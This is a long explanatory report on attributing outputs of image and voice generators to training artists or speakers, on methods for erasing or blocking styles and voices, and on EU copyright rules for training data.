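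$$\tau_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{gen}},t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{\setminus i}}(x_t^{\text{gen}},t)\right\|^2$$

They don't have the second model, so they approximate it. They assume that small changes in the weights change the prediction in proportion, then use one step of Newton's method, a standard optimisation technique, to estimate how the weights would have differed without picture $i$. At each denoising step this gives

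$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left\|\frac{g(x^{\text{gen}})^\top\,[G^\top G]^{-1}\,g(x_i)\,r_i}{1-g(x_i)^\top[G^\top G]^{-1}g(x_i)}\right\|^2$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient, which measures how the noise prediction for picture $x$ changes with each weight. The matrix $G$ stacks the gradients of all the training pictures, and $r_i$ is the model's remaining error on picture $i$.

A training picture gets a high score when it affected weights that also matter for the generated picture. The term $[G^\top G]^{-1}$ lowers the score when many other training pictures affect the same weights, because the model would have learned much the same thing from them. The denominator raises the score of a picture unlike the others. Even a small generator has tens of millions of weights, so Lin and colleagues compress each gradient to 32,768 numbers with a random projection.

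An earlier method, D-TRAK, compared the models' losses instead of their predictions. Lin and colleagues illustrate this method's weakness with the example of a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs. If the model generates a cat, and a version trained without cats generates a dog from the same noise, the picture has changed completely but the loss may be about the same. They tested this by regenerating 60 pictures after deleting 1,000 random training pictures. The change in the picture correlated at 0.485 with the change in the noise prediction, but at only 0.257 with the change in loss.

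The DAS paper tests its scores by retraining the model on many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, it adds up the scores of the works included and uses the total to predict the retrained model's loss on a given picture. The "linear datamodeling score" is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual losses. For Stable Diffusion with an adapter trained on 12,500 paintings in five styles, DAS scored 32.8% on generated pictures, D-TRAK 23.9% and CLIP similarity 6.6%. DAS did best, but a correlation of about 0.33 is modest. The test also uses sums over large random subsets, so it doesn't show whether the score for any one artist is right.

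### Unlearning the output

Another approach is to make the model unlearn the generated picture, then treat the training pictures it now handles worse as the influential ones. Unlearning a picture means adjusting the model until it handles that picture about as badly as if it had learned nothing about it. Researchers unlearn the generated picture because unlearning every training picture in turn would take too long. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut doesn't establish cause and effect, although earlier experiments found that its results correlate with those from unlearning training pictures.

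Their own method, which Sony AI published in May 2026, is called MUCS. It copies the original model $F_1$ and trains the copy $F_2$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(z,F_2)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(L(\hat z,F_2),\,L_{\text{null}}\right)\right]$$

where $L$ is the model's error, $z$ is a training picture and $\hat z$ is the generated one. The first term keeps the copy good at the original training data, and the second makes it worse at the generated picture. $L_{\text{null}}$ is the error of an untrained network, which limits how bad the copy can usefully get, and $\lambda$ is set to 0.2. Training stops when the error on the generated picture reaches 95% of that limit.

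MUCS then scores each training picture $z_i$ by how much its error rose, averaged over $N=100$ samples of noise:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{L_j(z_i,F_2)-L_j(z_i,F_1)}{L_j(z_i,F_2)+L_j(z_i,F_1)}$$

Because of the division, the same rise in error scores higher when the error started smaller. An error that goes from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Both models get the same noise for each training picture, because a different draw of noise can easily change the error more than the unlearning does. In one test, using different draws lowered accuracy by 19%.

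To evaluate the scores, Serrà and colleagues deleted the 2% of training pictures that scored highest for each of 20 generated pictures, up to 40% of the data in total. They then retrained the model and generated the 20 pictures again from the same noise, repeating the whole procedure six times. The table gives the probability that a picture changed more after these deletions than after random ones, averaged over four measures of similarity, where guessing would give 0.5.

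| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ArtBench (artworks) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Attribution by Unlearning (earlier method) | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |

MUCS finds training pictures that matter to an output, at least in small models that make pictures of 64 by 64 pixels or less. It took about 24 minutes per picture on ArtBench with a high-end processor, compared with a few seconds for CLIP. Because it runs two models 100 times on every training picture, it would take far longer with a collection of billions.

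The poor results for the earlier unlearning method matter for music because Sony researchers had adapted that method to songs. In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) used it on a text-to-music generator trained on 115,000 tracks. They chose its settings by unlearning tracks from the training data, each of which should be its own strongest influence. This check is sensible but easier than tracing a newly generated song, which has no identical track to find. Serrà and colleagues tuned the earlier method only on CIFAR-10, and it is sensitive to its settings, so their comparison may be too harsh. They also didn't test MUCS on music, so the evidence for tracing songs is much thinner than the evidence for pictures.

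### An ensemble with removable artists

DAS and MUCS both estimate the results of retraining. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) instead designed a generator from which they could remove any artist without retraining.

Dai and Gifford's generator is an ensemble of diffusion models trained separately on different but overlapping parts of the data. At each step, every model predicts the noise, and the ensemble averages the predictions. To remove an artist, Dai and Gifford switch off every model that trained on the artist's work and average the predictions of the rest.

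This works only if switching off those models doesn't remove anyone else completely. So they give each artist a code of ones and zeros, and a model trains on the artist's work only if the code has a one in that model's position. All the codes have the same number of ones. Here is a small example with four models and six artists:

| Artist | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
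| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing artist A means switching off models 1 and 2. Models 3 and 4 were not trained on A's work, but every other artist's work was used to train at least one of them. The same holds whichever artist is removed, because two different codes with the same number of ones must each have a one where the other has a zero. The number of available codes grows very quickly with the number of models, reaching 705,432 for 22 models with half of them assigned to each artist. According to an earlier version of the study, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), most of the ensembles had 22 models.

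Dai and Gifford generate a picture $y$ with the full ensemble. They then regenerate it from the same noise with each unit $i$ of the training data removed in turn, where a unit can be one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. The "counterfactual radius" is the largest change they find:

$$\text{CR}(y)=\max_i\,d(y,\,y'_i)$$

The distance $d$ compares either the pictures' pixels or their embeddings. A small radius means no single unit made much difference to the picture.

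### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections, including handwritten digits, clothing, celebrity photographs and art. The more images an ensemble had trained on, the smaller the average radius of its pictures. They call this "attribution decay". A simple curve based on the number of training images explained 85% of the variation in average radius when it was measured by pixel distance, and 59% when it was measured with embeddings.

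An alternative explanation is that one image makes up a smaller share of a larger collection, so removing it should matter less. To rule this out, the researchers divided the digits at random into 96 units, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data regardless of the collection's size. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 images to 8,192. It also fell when they kept constant the number of times each model saw each image.

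The ensemble's design could also have affected the results. Averaging many models might dilute an artist's influence compared with an ordinary generator, but removing an artist typically switches off half the models, which could change the picture for unrelated reasons and make the radius too large. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test with ordinary diffusion models. They trained one model on 256 pictures of digits and another on 1,024, then retrained each model repeatedly, leaving out a different picture each time, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was again smaller with the larger training set, and pictures of clothing gave the same result.

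This is good evidence that the ensembles didn't create the effect. But the retraining tests removed only single images of digits or clothing, so they don't confirm the result for artists.

Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits made only of black and white pixels and generated 3,731 new ones. Attribution failed completely for 14 of them, because no removal of training data changed a single pixel. According to the 2024 version of the paper, they had grouped the training digits into 190 units, and each model had seen only about a tenth of the data rather than the usual half. Fully unattributable outputs therefore exist, but the experiment didn't measure how common they are in a commercial generator.

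### The evidence about artists

Only two of the 24 ensembles treated each artist as a unit. One trained on 1,336 artworks by 744 artists, and the other on 50,000 artworks. Pictures from the second had much smaller radii ($p<10^{-22}$).

With the smaller ensemble, the training work closest to one generated picture was *Man in Prayer*, by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When Dai and Gifford removed all of Campin's works, the ensemble produced a significantly different picture. With the larger ensemble, the training work closest to another generated picture was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*. Removing all of Jones's works left that picture largely unchanged.

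However, the two collections differ in more than size. The smaller one, MetFaces, consists of faces from artworks and averages fewer than two images per artist. The larger one, ArtBench, covers ten artistic styles and averages about 24 images per artist. The MetFaces ensemble also made noticeably blurrier pictures. The tiny $p$-value shows that the two ensembles behave differently, but not that size is the reason. The best support for size as the reason comes from the other 22 ensembles, where the same pattern appears with single images and with people.

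The removal may also have been incomplete. Both art ensembles used Stable Diffusion's ready-made network for compressing images, and the 2024 version warns that this network may have been trained on some of the same images. Because the network handles compression, it probably contributes little of any artist's style. Still, in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford claims that the method deletes all influence of an input, which is a little too strong for the art experiments.

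Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's large diffusion models, some of which train on about a billion images, thousands of times more than their largest ensemble used. The trend suggests this is true of the average picture, but they note that even very large models occasionally produce a near-copy of a training image, and such a copy may well be attributable.

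### Matches that survive the artist's removal

A close match between an output and an artist's work doesn't prove that the model learned from that work. Dai and Gifford tested this by finding the training image closest to each generated picture, removing the unit of training data that contained it, and generating the picture again. If the new picture is still closest to the removed image, training on that image can't explain the match.

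Some matches change for unrelated reasons, such as switching off half the models, so they correct for this:

$$\text{False attribution rate}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of matches that stay the same after removing the matched unit, and $p_2$ is the share that stay the same after removing a different unit chosen at random. If 45% stay the same after the first kind of removal and 90% after the second, the false attribution rate is 50%.

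The rate was higher for ensembles trained on more data. To see the trend more clearly, Dai and Gifford trained two long series of ensembles, one on digits and one on clothing, and the rate rose almost steadily as the training sets grew. They compared pictures by their pixels and with general embeddings such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, so these rates don't apply directly to CSD or IntroStyle, though the reasoning does. A better style fingerprint would measure resemblance more accurately, but the resemblance could still have come from somewhere else in the training data.

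Music has the same problem. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, used audio embeddings to compare a generator's output with the roughly five million clips it had trained on. A list of the closest clips could help a musician find out whose work a new song sounds like, but presenting it as a list of the song's sources would be misleading. As Choi and colleagues point out, similarity depends on how the chosen embedding represents music, which may be quite different from how the generator represents it.

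### When the prompt names the artist

Attribution decay may not apply to the requests that artists worry about most, which ask for a picture "in the style of" a particular painter. The study doesn't test what happens to such requests when researchers remove that painter's works, because the only ensembles that took text prompts were trained on photographs of celebrities.

Removing an artist's works from the training data would probably change the output more when the prompt names the artist, because Verma and colleagues found that a model typically needs a few hundred captioned pictures to imitate a named artist. If the prompt only asks for a pond at sunset, thousands of other pictures could make up for the missing ones. Tests on the benchmark of prompted artists don't settle this, because they checked attribution features against the name in the prompt and not against a model trained without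 the artist.

Even a large change might show only that the model no longer links the artist's name to the style, not that it can no longer produce the style. Researchers could test this by removing an artist from a model trained on captioned art, then comparing the effect on prompts that name the artist with the effect on prompts that only describe the style.

Fine-tuned models are a much easier case. When someone trains an adapter on a dozen works by one illustrator, removing those works leaves nothing to train on, so the adapter's effect depends on them. A list of the training pictures is then nearly enough to trace the style to the illustrator, but the list can be hard to get because the person who trained the adapter may not want to share it.

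### Influence without a single source

Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because large collections are redundant, so the model can learn the same things from many different pictures and doesn't need any one of them. Dai gives the example of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* in Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*. Even if a developer removed all of Hockney's work, parodies and glimpses of the painting elsewhere in the data might be enough for a model to produce something like it.

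The leave-one-out test can miss an artist's influence when the model could have learned the same technique from someone else. Suppose a model could learn a certain way of painting water from either Monet or Sisley. Removing one painter's works from the training data would not change the image, because the other's would remain, but removing both would. The test would credit neither painter, even though the model learned the technique from both.

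Dai argues in the MIT article that data didn't affect an output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. That definition is reasonable for some purposes, such as privacy, where a person mainly wants to know whether being in the data makes a difference. It is less convincing as an account of who contributed. Voters in a landslide election decide the result together even though removing any one vote wouldn't change it, and an artist's works could likewise contribute to an output that would be the same without them.

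The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the credit by averaging the effect of adding each artist over every order in which the artists could join the training data. In the example, whichever painter is added first accounts for the whole effect, so Monet and Sisley each get half the credit. Lin and colleagues note that such methods usually require training thousands of models.

Dai and Gifford agree that their results don't rule out attribution to larger groups of works. An output might well depend on Impressionism as a whole without depending on any one Impressionist, so their findings can be compatible with those for MUCS. Serrà and colleagues deleted 2% of the training data for each picture, which for ArtBench is about 1,000 works, or the number by 42 average artists in the collection. They also chose works that seemed to matter for that picture, whereas Dai and Gifford's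 96 units were random.

That would be little help to an individual artist. Basing musicians' pay on attribution, as proposed in *Computational Copyright* (2023) and Luyang Zhang and colleagues' *A Market Framework for Attribution-Aware Compensation in Generative Music* (2026), requires telling creators apart. Zhang and colleagues trace outputs to whole catalogues instead of single songs, which should give a stronger signal. But a catalogue is still one creator's work, and Dai and Gifford found that attribution in images weakened at that level.

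Attribution decay also gives developers an incentive to collect more people's work, because their outputs then become harder to trace to any one artist. Dai calls it ironic that, if training is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". A company using an ensemble could keep generating pictures until it got one with a very small radius, then offer that radius as proof that the picture didn't depend on any particular artist. Gifford thinks companies should adopt this kind of check if they want to claim that their outputs aren't derivative.

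The check would not show whether the developer had permission to use the training data. A developer can train a model on an artist's entire portfolio against the artist's wishes, and the model can still produce pictures that would look the same without that training. An attribution score near zero therefore doesn't show that the developer respected an artist's refusal. The artist needs evidence of what the model was trained on, such as the developer's records.

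## Can a detected style be blocked or removed?

If an artist refuses consent, a company that runs a generator can reject requests for the artist's style, suppress the style while the model generates an image, or change the model's weights so that it no longer produces the style. The last two are forms of concept erasure, which means changing a trained model, or how it runs, to stop it from producing a chosen style, person or object.

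### Turning requests away

The simplest safeguard is a filter that looks for artists' names in prompts. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* tests one that deletes the name and related words before generation. The filter failed on prompts that described Van Gogh's brushstrokes and colours without naming him, and on prompts with his name misspelled or written in another language. The examples cover only Van Gogh, but other artists' names would be just as easy to avoid.

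A company can also run a style detector on finished pictures and block the ones that match. This works however the user words the prompt, but each false positive withholds a picture from a user who did nothing wrong.

With voices, the company can check the reference recording. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that compares this recording with those of speakers who have refused, and substitutes someone else's recording if the similarity is above 0.86. With one refused speaker, the similarity between the generated speech and that speaker's voice fell from 0.88 to 0.63, as intended. But permitted speakers' similarity to their own voices also fell, from 0.87 to 0.63, so the filter must have replaced nearly everyone's recording. A filter given each speaker's true identity left permitted speakers at 0.87. The threshold was the software's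 default, and a better-tuned filter would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Changing the weights

Many concept erasure methods retrain the model. A typical one is ESD, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It reverses the prompt's usual pull, training the generator to move away from an unwanted concept $c$ instead of towards it. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, give the prediction that the retrained model has to match:

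$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{none}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

The predictions on the right come from the original model, and $\eta$ sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the concept. If the model draws Van Gogh's style partly with weights for thick paint and strong yellows, retraining may weaken those features in other pictures too.

Side effects like this can be severe. When Tian and colleagues used another method, MACE, to erase 100 artists at once, the model also lost most of its ability to draw celebrities. Face-recognition software identified the right celebrity in 89% of the original model's pictures, 11% after erasure with MACE, and 82% after erasure with ESD.

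Erasing an artist's style seems to harm unrelated pictures almost as much as those of similar artists. After each erasure, the style purification team compared the damage to 24 other concepts, eight of them closely related to the erased one, eight moderately related and eight distant. If the damage were even, each group would account for a third of it. When the erased concept was an artist's style, the closely related group accounted for 34.5% and the distant group for 32.5%. When it was an object, the figures were 39.4% and 29.4%. These are shares of the total damage, so they don't show how much any one artist's style changed.

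Many erasure methods try to limit the damage by retraining on a list of concepts to preserve, which is harder if the damage can turn up anywhere. The same team also found that the effect of erasing a style was spread over much more of the model than the effect of erasing a celebrity, and modestly more than that of erasing an object. They copied cross-attention layers one at a time from an erased model into the original. The three most influential of the 16 layers accounted for 48% of the total effect for artists' styles, 54% for objects and 84% for celebrities.

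### Switching off one feature

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, suppress features found by a sparse autoencoder without changing the model's weights. They used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark's version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. They removed the model's cross-attention blocks one at a time and chose the block whose removal almost eliminated the style.

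This block produces 1,280 activations for each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. The autoencoder represents each cell's activations using about 32 of 20,480 possible features. Cywiński and Deja trained it on activations collected across 50 generation steps from 81,600 prompts covering all 50 styles.

To find the features for a style $c$, they compare each feature's share of the total activity in pictures with and without the style:

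$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$, $D_c$ contains activations from pictures in the style, and $D_{\neg c}$ contains activations from the rest. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator.) A feature that accounts for 6% of the activity in cartoons and 0.5% in everything else scores 0.055 for the cartoon style. They compute the scores separately at each step, and for styles keep only the highest-scoring feature.

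During generation, they change that feature's activation $f_i$ wherever it is above its average over all the pictures:

$$f_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i(D_c)\,f_i$$

For styles, $\gamma$ is −1, so the feature becomes negative and pushes the picture away from the style. The autoencoder then turns the features back into activations. The program adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which keeps the rest of the picture close to the original.

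The table compares SAeUron with three methods that change the weights. Classifiers judged whether each picture showed the style or object in the prompt. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a reference set, and lower is better.

| Method | Target style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 61.4 |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 65.6 |
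| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 61.1 |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 182.0 |

SAeUron removed slightly less of the target style than ESD but did far less damage to other styles. It kept working as the researchers removed six styles in turn, including Van Gogh's and ukiyo-e, the Japanese print style. The features seem to control the styles, because turning them up with an empty prompt produced pictures in those styles. The method makes generation about 10% slower.

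However, these averages could hide damage to a style similar to Van Gogh's. The same 1.3% failure rate for other-style pictures could come from an unnoticeable loss spread over all 49 styles, or from failures in about 64% of the pictures in the style closest to his.

An artist's style is harder to remove if they join the registry after the autoencoder has been trained. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on only 25 of the styles, it removed 99.8% of those but only 51.0% of the 25 it hadn't seen. Removing the unseen styles also did more damage, with only 67.4% of pictures in other styles still recognisable. Adding a new artist would therefore probably mean retraining the autoencoder, and training took 59 hours on one graphics processor. A single feature may be enough to remove a style only because the benchmark's 50 styles are fairly distinct. It is much less likely to be enough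 for one illustrator among thousands.

Later methods try to separate concepts more cleanly. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training signal that keeps the feature patterns of different concepts apart.

### Checking for the artist first

Tian and colleagues' method acts on the prompt before it reaches the part of the model that generates the image. They trained an autoencoder with 524,288 possible features on the text encoder's activations, using captions and prompts that named 200 artists and 200 celebrities. Training took less than an hour on one processor.

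For each refused artist, they list the features that the name activates most strongly. They then remove any feature that also appears on the lists for permitted artists or ordinary captions:

$$F_{\text{erase}} = F_{\text{refused}} \setminus F_{\text{permitted}}$$

For example, if a refused name activates features 3, 17 and 52, and a permitted name also activates 17, only 3 and 52 remain. If there are several refused artists, the program combines their remaining features into one set. It then multiplies these features by a negative number and rebuilds the text embedding.

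Comparing the rebuilt embedding $\hat e$ with the original embedding $e$ also works as a classifier. If the prompt contained a refused artist, the suppression changes the embedding a lot, so the difference $\|e - \hat e\|^2$ is large and the generator uses $\hat e$. If the difference is below a threshold, the generator uses $e$, so the picture is exactly what it would have been without the safeguard.

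The researchers erased 100 refused artists at once and checked 100 permitted ones. For the refused artists, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 29.7 to 19.9. For the permitted artists, it stayed at 29.0, and their pictures were essentially unchanged overall. The two lists happen to include some artists with similar styles. For example, Charles Angrand was refused and Albert Dubois-Pillet was permitted, though both were Neo-Impressionists who painted with small dots.

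That is less impressive than it looks, because the permitted artists were in the autoencoder's training data and on the list of concepts to preserve. Every test prompt for an artist also included the artist's name, so a text search could have sorted the prompts just as well. The method might do better than a text search on misspellings or descriptions, but Tian and colleagues tested resistance to evasive prompts only for sexual content. If a user describes dotted paint and pale light without naming anyone, the classifier may not detect the style.

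It can also flag prompts wrongly. With the threshold set to catch every refused concept, it let through more than 95% of 10,000 prompts from real users. Some of the prompts it flagged may have named a refused artist, and a busy service would need to know how many.

Blocking an artist's style often works more like rejecting the request than like producing the same picture in a different style. When the researchers applied the method at various layers of the text encoder, including the one they chose, some requests for an artist's style produced a photograph of a person, although the original pictures contained no people. The test prompts asked only for a picture by the artist or in the artist's style, so it is unknown from these tests whether a user who asked for a bicycle would still get one.

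### Separating style from content

Style purification is meant to remove an artist's style from an image while keeping what the user asked for, such as a bicycle. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* describes CAPE, a method that requires no training. It looks for directions in the model's activations that represent the style and weakens them during generation.

Suppose a user asks for a village in the style of Van Gogh. CAPE runs the model on three prompts:

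- the anchor, A, is the village in Van Gogh's style
- the positive, P, is something else in Van Gogh's style, such as a bicycle
- the negative, N, is the village in another artist's style

A and P have the style in common, while A and N have the content in common. CAPE searches for directions $u$ that maximise

$$J(u) = \frac{u^\top S\,u}{u^\top (B + \lambda C)\,u}$$

The three matrices come from covariances, which measure how the activations for two prompts vary together. $S$ is the covariance of A with P multiplied by its own transpose, so the numerator is large when the two Van Gogh prompts share the direction. $C$ is the same product for A and N, so the denominator is large when the two village prompts share it. $B$, the covariance of A with itself, corrects for directions along which A's activations simply vary a lot, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for shared content.

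CAPE keeps the 15 best directions and weakens them in the self-attention layers. For patch $i$ of the picture, it changes the value $V_i$, the information that the patch passes on, to

$$V_i' = V_i - \gamma_i\,\text{proj}(V_i)$$

where $\text{proj}(V_i)$ is the part of $V_i$ that lies along the style directions. It treats the keys, which affect where the information goes, in the same way. The strength $\gamma_i$ ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 and is higher where the style is stronger, so a swirling sky changes more than a plain wall. CAPE leaves the queries alone because they have more influence on the layout.

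The team compared CAPE with seven other methods on seven artists, using three prompts and five random seeds for each. The table gives the results for CAPE and the two methods that did best on the other style measures. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Change in texture | Change in CSD embedding | Drop in CLIP style score | Objects still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 0.149 | 0.248 | 3.01 | 97.5% |
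| MACE | 0.108 | 0.274 | 4.88 | 97.3% |
| ESD | 0.097 | 0.366 | 4.30 | 93.4% |

CAPE changed texture most, but ESD changed the CSD style embedding more than CAPE did. MACE lowered the CLIP style score more than CAPE did, while keeping almost as many objects recognisable. The team argues that ESD and MACE score well partly because they change the whole picture. This is plausible, and the team's example pictures support it, but large changes to a picture could also raise the texture score.

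There is also little evidence that CAPE separates style from content as its formula implies. On new examples, its directions scored 10.157 for shared style and 10.170 for shared content. Swapping the positive and negative prompts should have made it target content, but this hardly changed those two scores, and the CLIP style score still fell by 2.6 points, compared with 2.7 before the swap. Even 15 random directions lowered the CLIP style score by 1.7. The team acknowledges that style and content overlap heavily inside the model. CAPE probably weakens brushwork while leaving most objects intact, but its adjustments to keys and values may contribute more to this than the three prompts.

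According to the paper, CAPE may struggle with styles that depend on composition or the shapes of objects. If the model had managed to imitate the expressions and characters Mengert cares about most, CAPE might therefore remove her brush textures but leave those expressions and characters.

CAPE runs only when a user requests the protected style, so it doesn't affect the styles of other painters or the wider movement as long as the company identifies the request correctly. The researchers knew which artist each test prompt was meant to evoke, but a company would need a detector to identify the artist. If the detector misidentified a Gauguin request as a Van Gogh request, CAPE would probably remove much of what the two painters share.

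### Refusing to speak in someone's voice

Retraining VoiceBox without ten speakers' recordings barely reduced its ability to clone their voices, so Kim and colleagues instead trained it to ignore recordings of those speakers. In their method, teacher-guided unlearning, the original model generates speech from a text without a reference recording, so the voice is random. A copy learns to produce that same speech even when given a recording of one of the ten speakers. The copy also continues its ordinary training on permitted speakers.

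Replacing a refused speaker's voice with a random one is safer than distorting it in a fixed way. If the model always raised the pitch, for example, a user could lower it again. Training the model to do badly on refused speakers also fails. One such method reduced similarity to the speaker's voice to 0.179, but it got 47% of the words wrong, so the model had mostly learned to produce noise.

Teacher-guided unlearning reduced the similarity to refused speakers from 0.708 to 0.169, about the level expected for two different people. For permitted speakers, it fell only from 0.649 to 0.631, and the share of wrong words rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. Twenty-five listeners rated how similar the copies sounded to the reference, from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 4.44 to 1.28 for refused speakers and rose from 4.47 to 4.67 for permitted speakers.

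Kim and colleagues also tested permitted speakers who sound like refused ones. Few of the picture studies run the equivalent test for artists. For permitted speakers' recordings with a similarity above 0.40 to some refused speaker, the model's copies were nearly as faithful as before (0.622, down from 0.637). But the model became slightly worse at repairing noisy recordings, and its random voices became less varied.

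These results didn't carry over to another generator, F5-TTS. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, by another team, applied teacher-guided unlearning to F5-TTS and compared the results with those of its own method, TruS, which needs no retraining. TruS removes the part of a refused speaker's activations that sets that speaker apart from the average of 30 permitted speakers. The table gives the average similarity between the generated speech and the reference speaker. The two generators' scores come from different voice-comparison software, so they aren't directly comparable.

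| Method and generator | Refused, before | Refused, after | Permitted, before | Permitted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided, VoiceBox | 0.708 | 0.169 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| Teacher-guided, F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.510 | 0.678 | 0.549 |
| TruS, F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.477 | 0.678 | 0.678 |

On F5-TTS, both methods left the generated voice partly similar to the refused speaker's. TruS worked about as well on people whose voices weren't in the training data, reducing the similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, and needed only one recording of each person. It would therefore suit a registry that adds people regularly better than teacher-guided unlearning, which took 430 hours on two processors. But TruS's perfect score for permitted speakers is an assumption. It is the original model's score, reused on the grounds that TruS doesn't alter the output for permitted speakers, which is true only if the system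 never mistakes one for someone who has refused.

A registry might also contain thousands of people. Kim and colleagues found that they could remove ten speakers from VoiceBox as effectively as one. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested larger numbers on StyleTTS2, another voice-cloning model. They measured how often a permitted speaker's copy was closer to its reference than a refused speaker's copy was, where chance is 0.5. The best retraining method scored 0.95 with one refused speaker, 0.77 with 15 and 0.64 with 100. With 100, refused speakers' copies still had a similarity of 0.72 to their references, and the similarity for permitted speakers had fallen from 0.87 to 0.78.

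Pushing the model away from one refused voice can also push it towards another. With 100 refused speakers, the generated speech had an average similarity of at least 0.91 to the closest of the other 99. But even the perfect filter scored 0.94, so the comparison software may rate many different people as alike.

### When anyone can run the model

A suppressed style can often be recovered. Cywiński and Deja argue that retraining a model to remove a concept often only masks it. When they ran an automated search for prompts that would restore erased styles, several retraining methods performed much worse, while SAeUron's performance hardly changed. Fine-tuning can also restore a style, since a dozen or so pictures can teach one even to a model trained on almost no art.

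SAeUron also has to be running to resist such prompts. Its autoencoder is an extra component between two blocks of the generator, and without it the model works as it did before. The same is true of CAPE, TruS and the text-encoder method. Users can't remove these safeguards if a company keeps its model on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave the safeguards out. Lertpetchpun and colleagues give this as their reason for changing the weights instead.

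Changes to the weights stay in the published file, so a user has to undo them deliberately. This may stop people who wouldn't make the effort, but it can't affect copies of the original model downloaded before the change. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also leave open whether someone could restore the voices they suppressed.

The Mengert case involved a model with open weights. Even if Stable Diffusion's developers had blocked Mengert's name on their own service and run a style detector on every picture, Kalu could still have fine-tuned a downloaded copy on her illustrations and posted the result.

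## What does the law let an artist forbid?

Hollie Mengert would have had little chance of stopping Ogbogu Kalu's model by claiming copyright in her style. A claim over the use of her pictures in training might have gone further, but clients such as Disney owned many of them and would have had to bring much of that claim themselves. Her main complaint was about the use of her name, which copyright doesn't protect. These rules differ between countries, and in December 2026 courts were still working out several of them.

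### Training in Europe and Britain

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends and correlations. Rightholders can opt out by reserving this use, and the exception then doesn't apply to their work. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group, notes that miners may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires.

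Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this exception covers training a generative model. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the EU's highest court its first formal advice on the question, in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google over news articles and the Gemini chatbot. He thinks the exception generally does cover training. His advice isn't binding, and he recommended that the judges leave the training questions unanswered. One reason was that nothing showed Google had trained on Like Company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Some of his views on these hypothetical points are also provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

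*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the two conditions he attaches. Developers may not collect from obvious pirate sites or get around technical locks, and they must respect a machine-readable opt-out. A robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that crawlers should leave alone, would count. A sentence in a site's terms of use might also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. But only a website's owner can set these opt-outs, so an illustrator can't use them to protect pictures on other people's sites.

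A separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit that assembled the image collection behind Stable Diffusion. He relied on an opt-out in a photo agency's terms and conditions. SAA, which represents screenwriters and directors, reports that a Hamburg court applied the research exception even though companies use the collection commercially. A higher court upheld the result in December 2025, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*.

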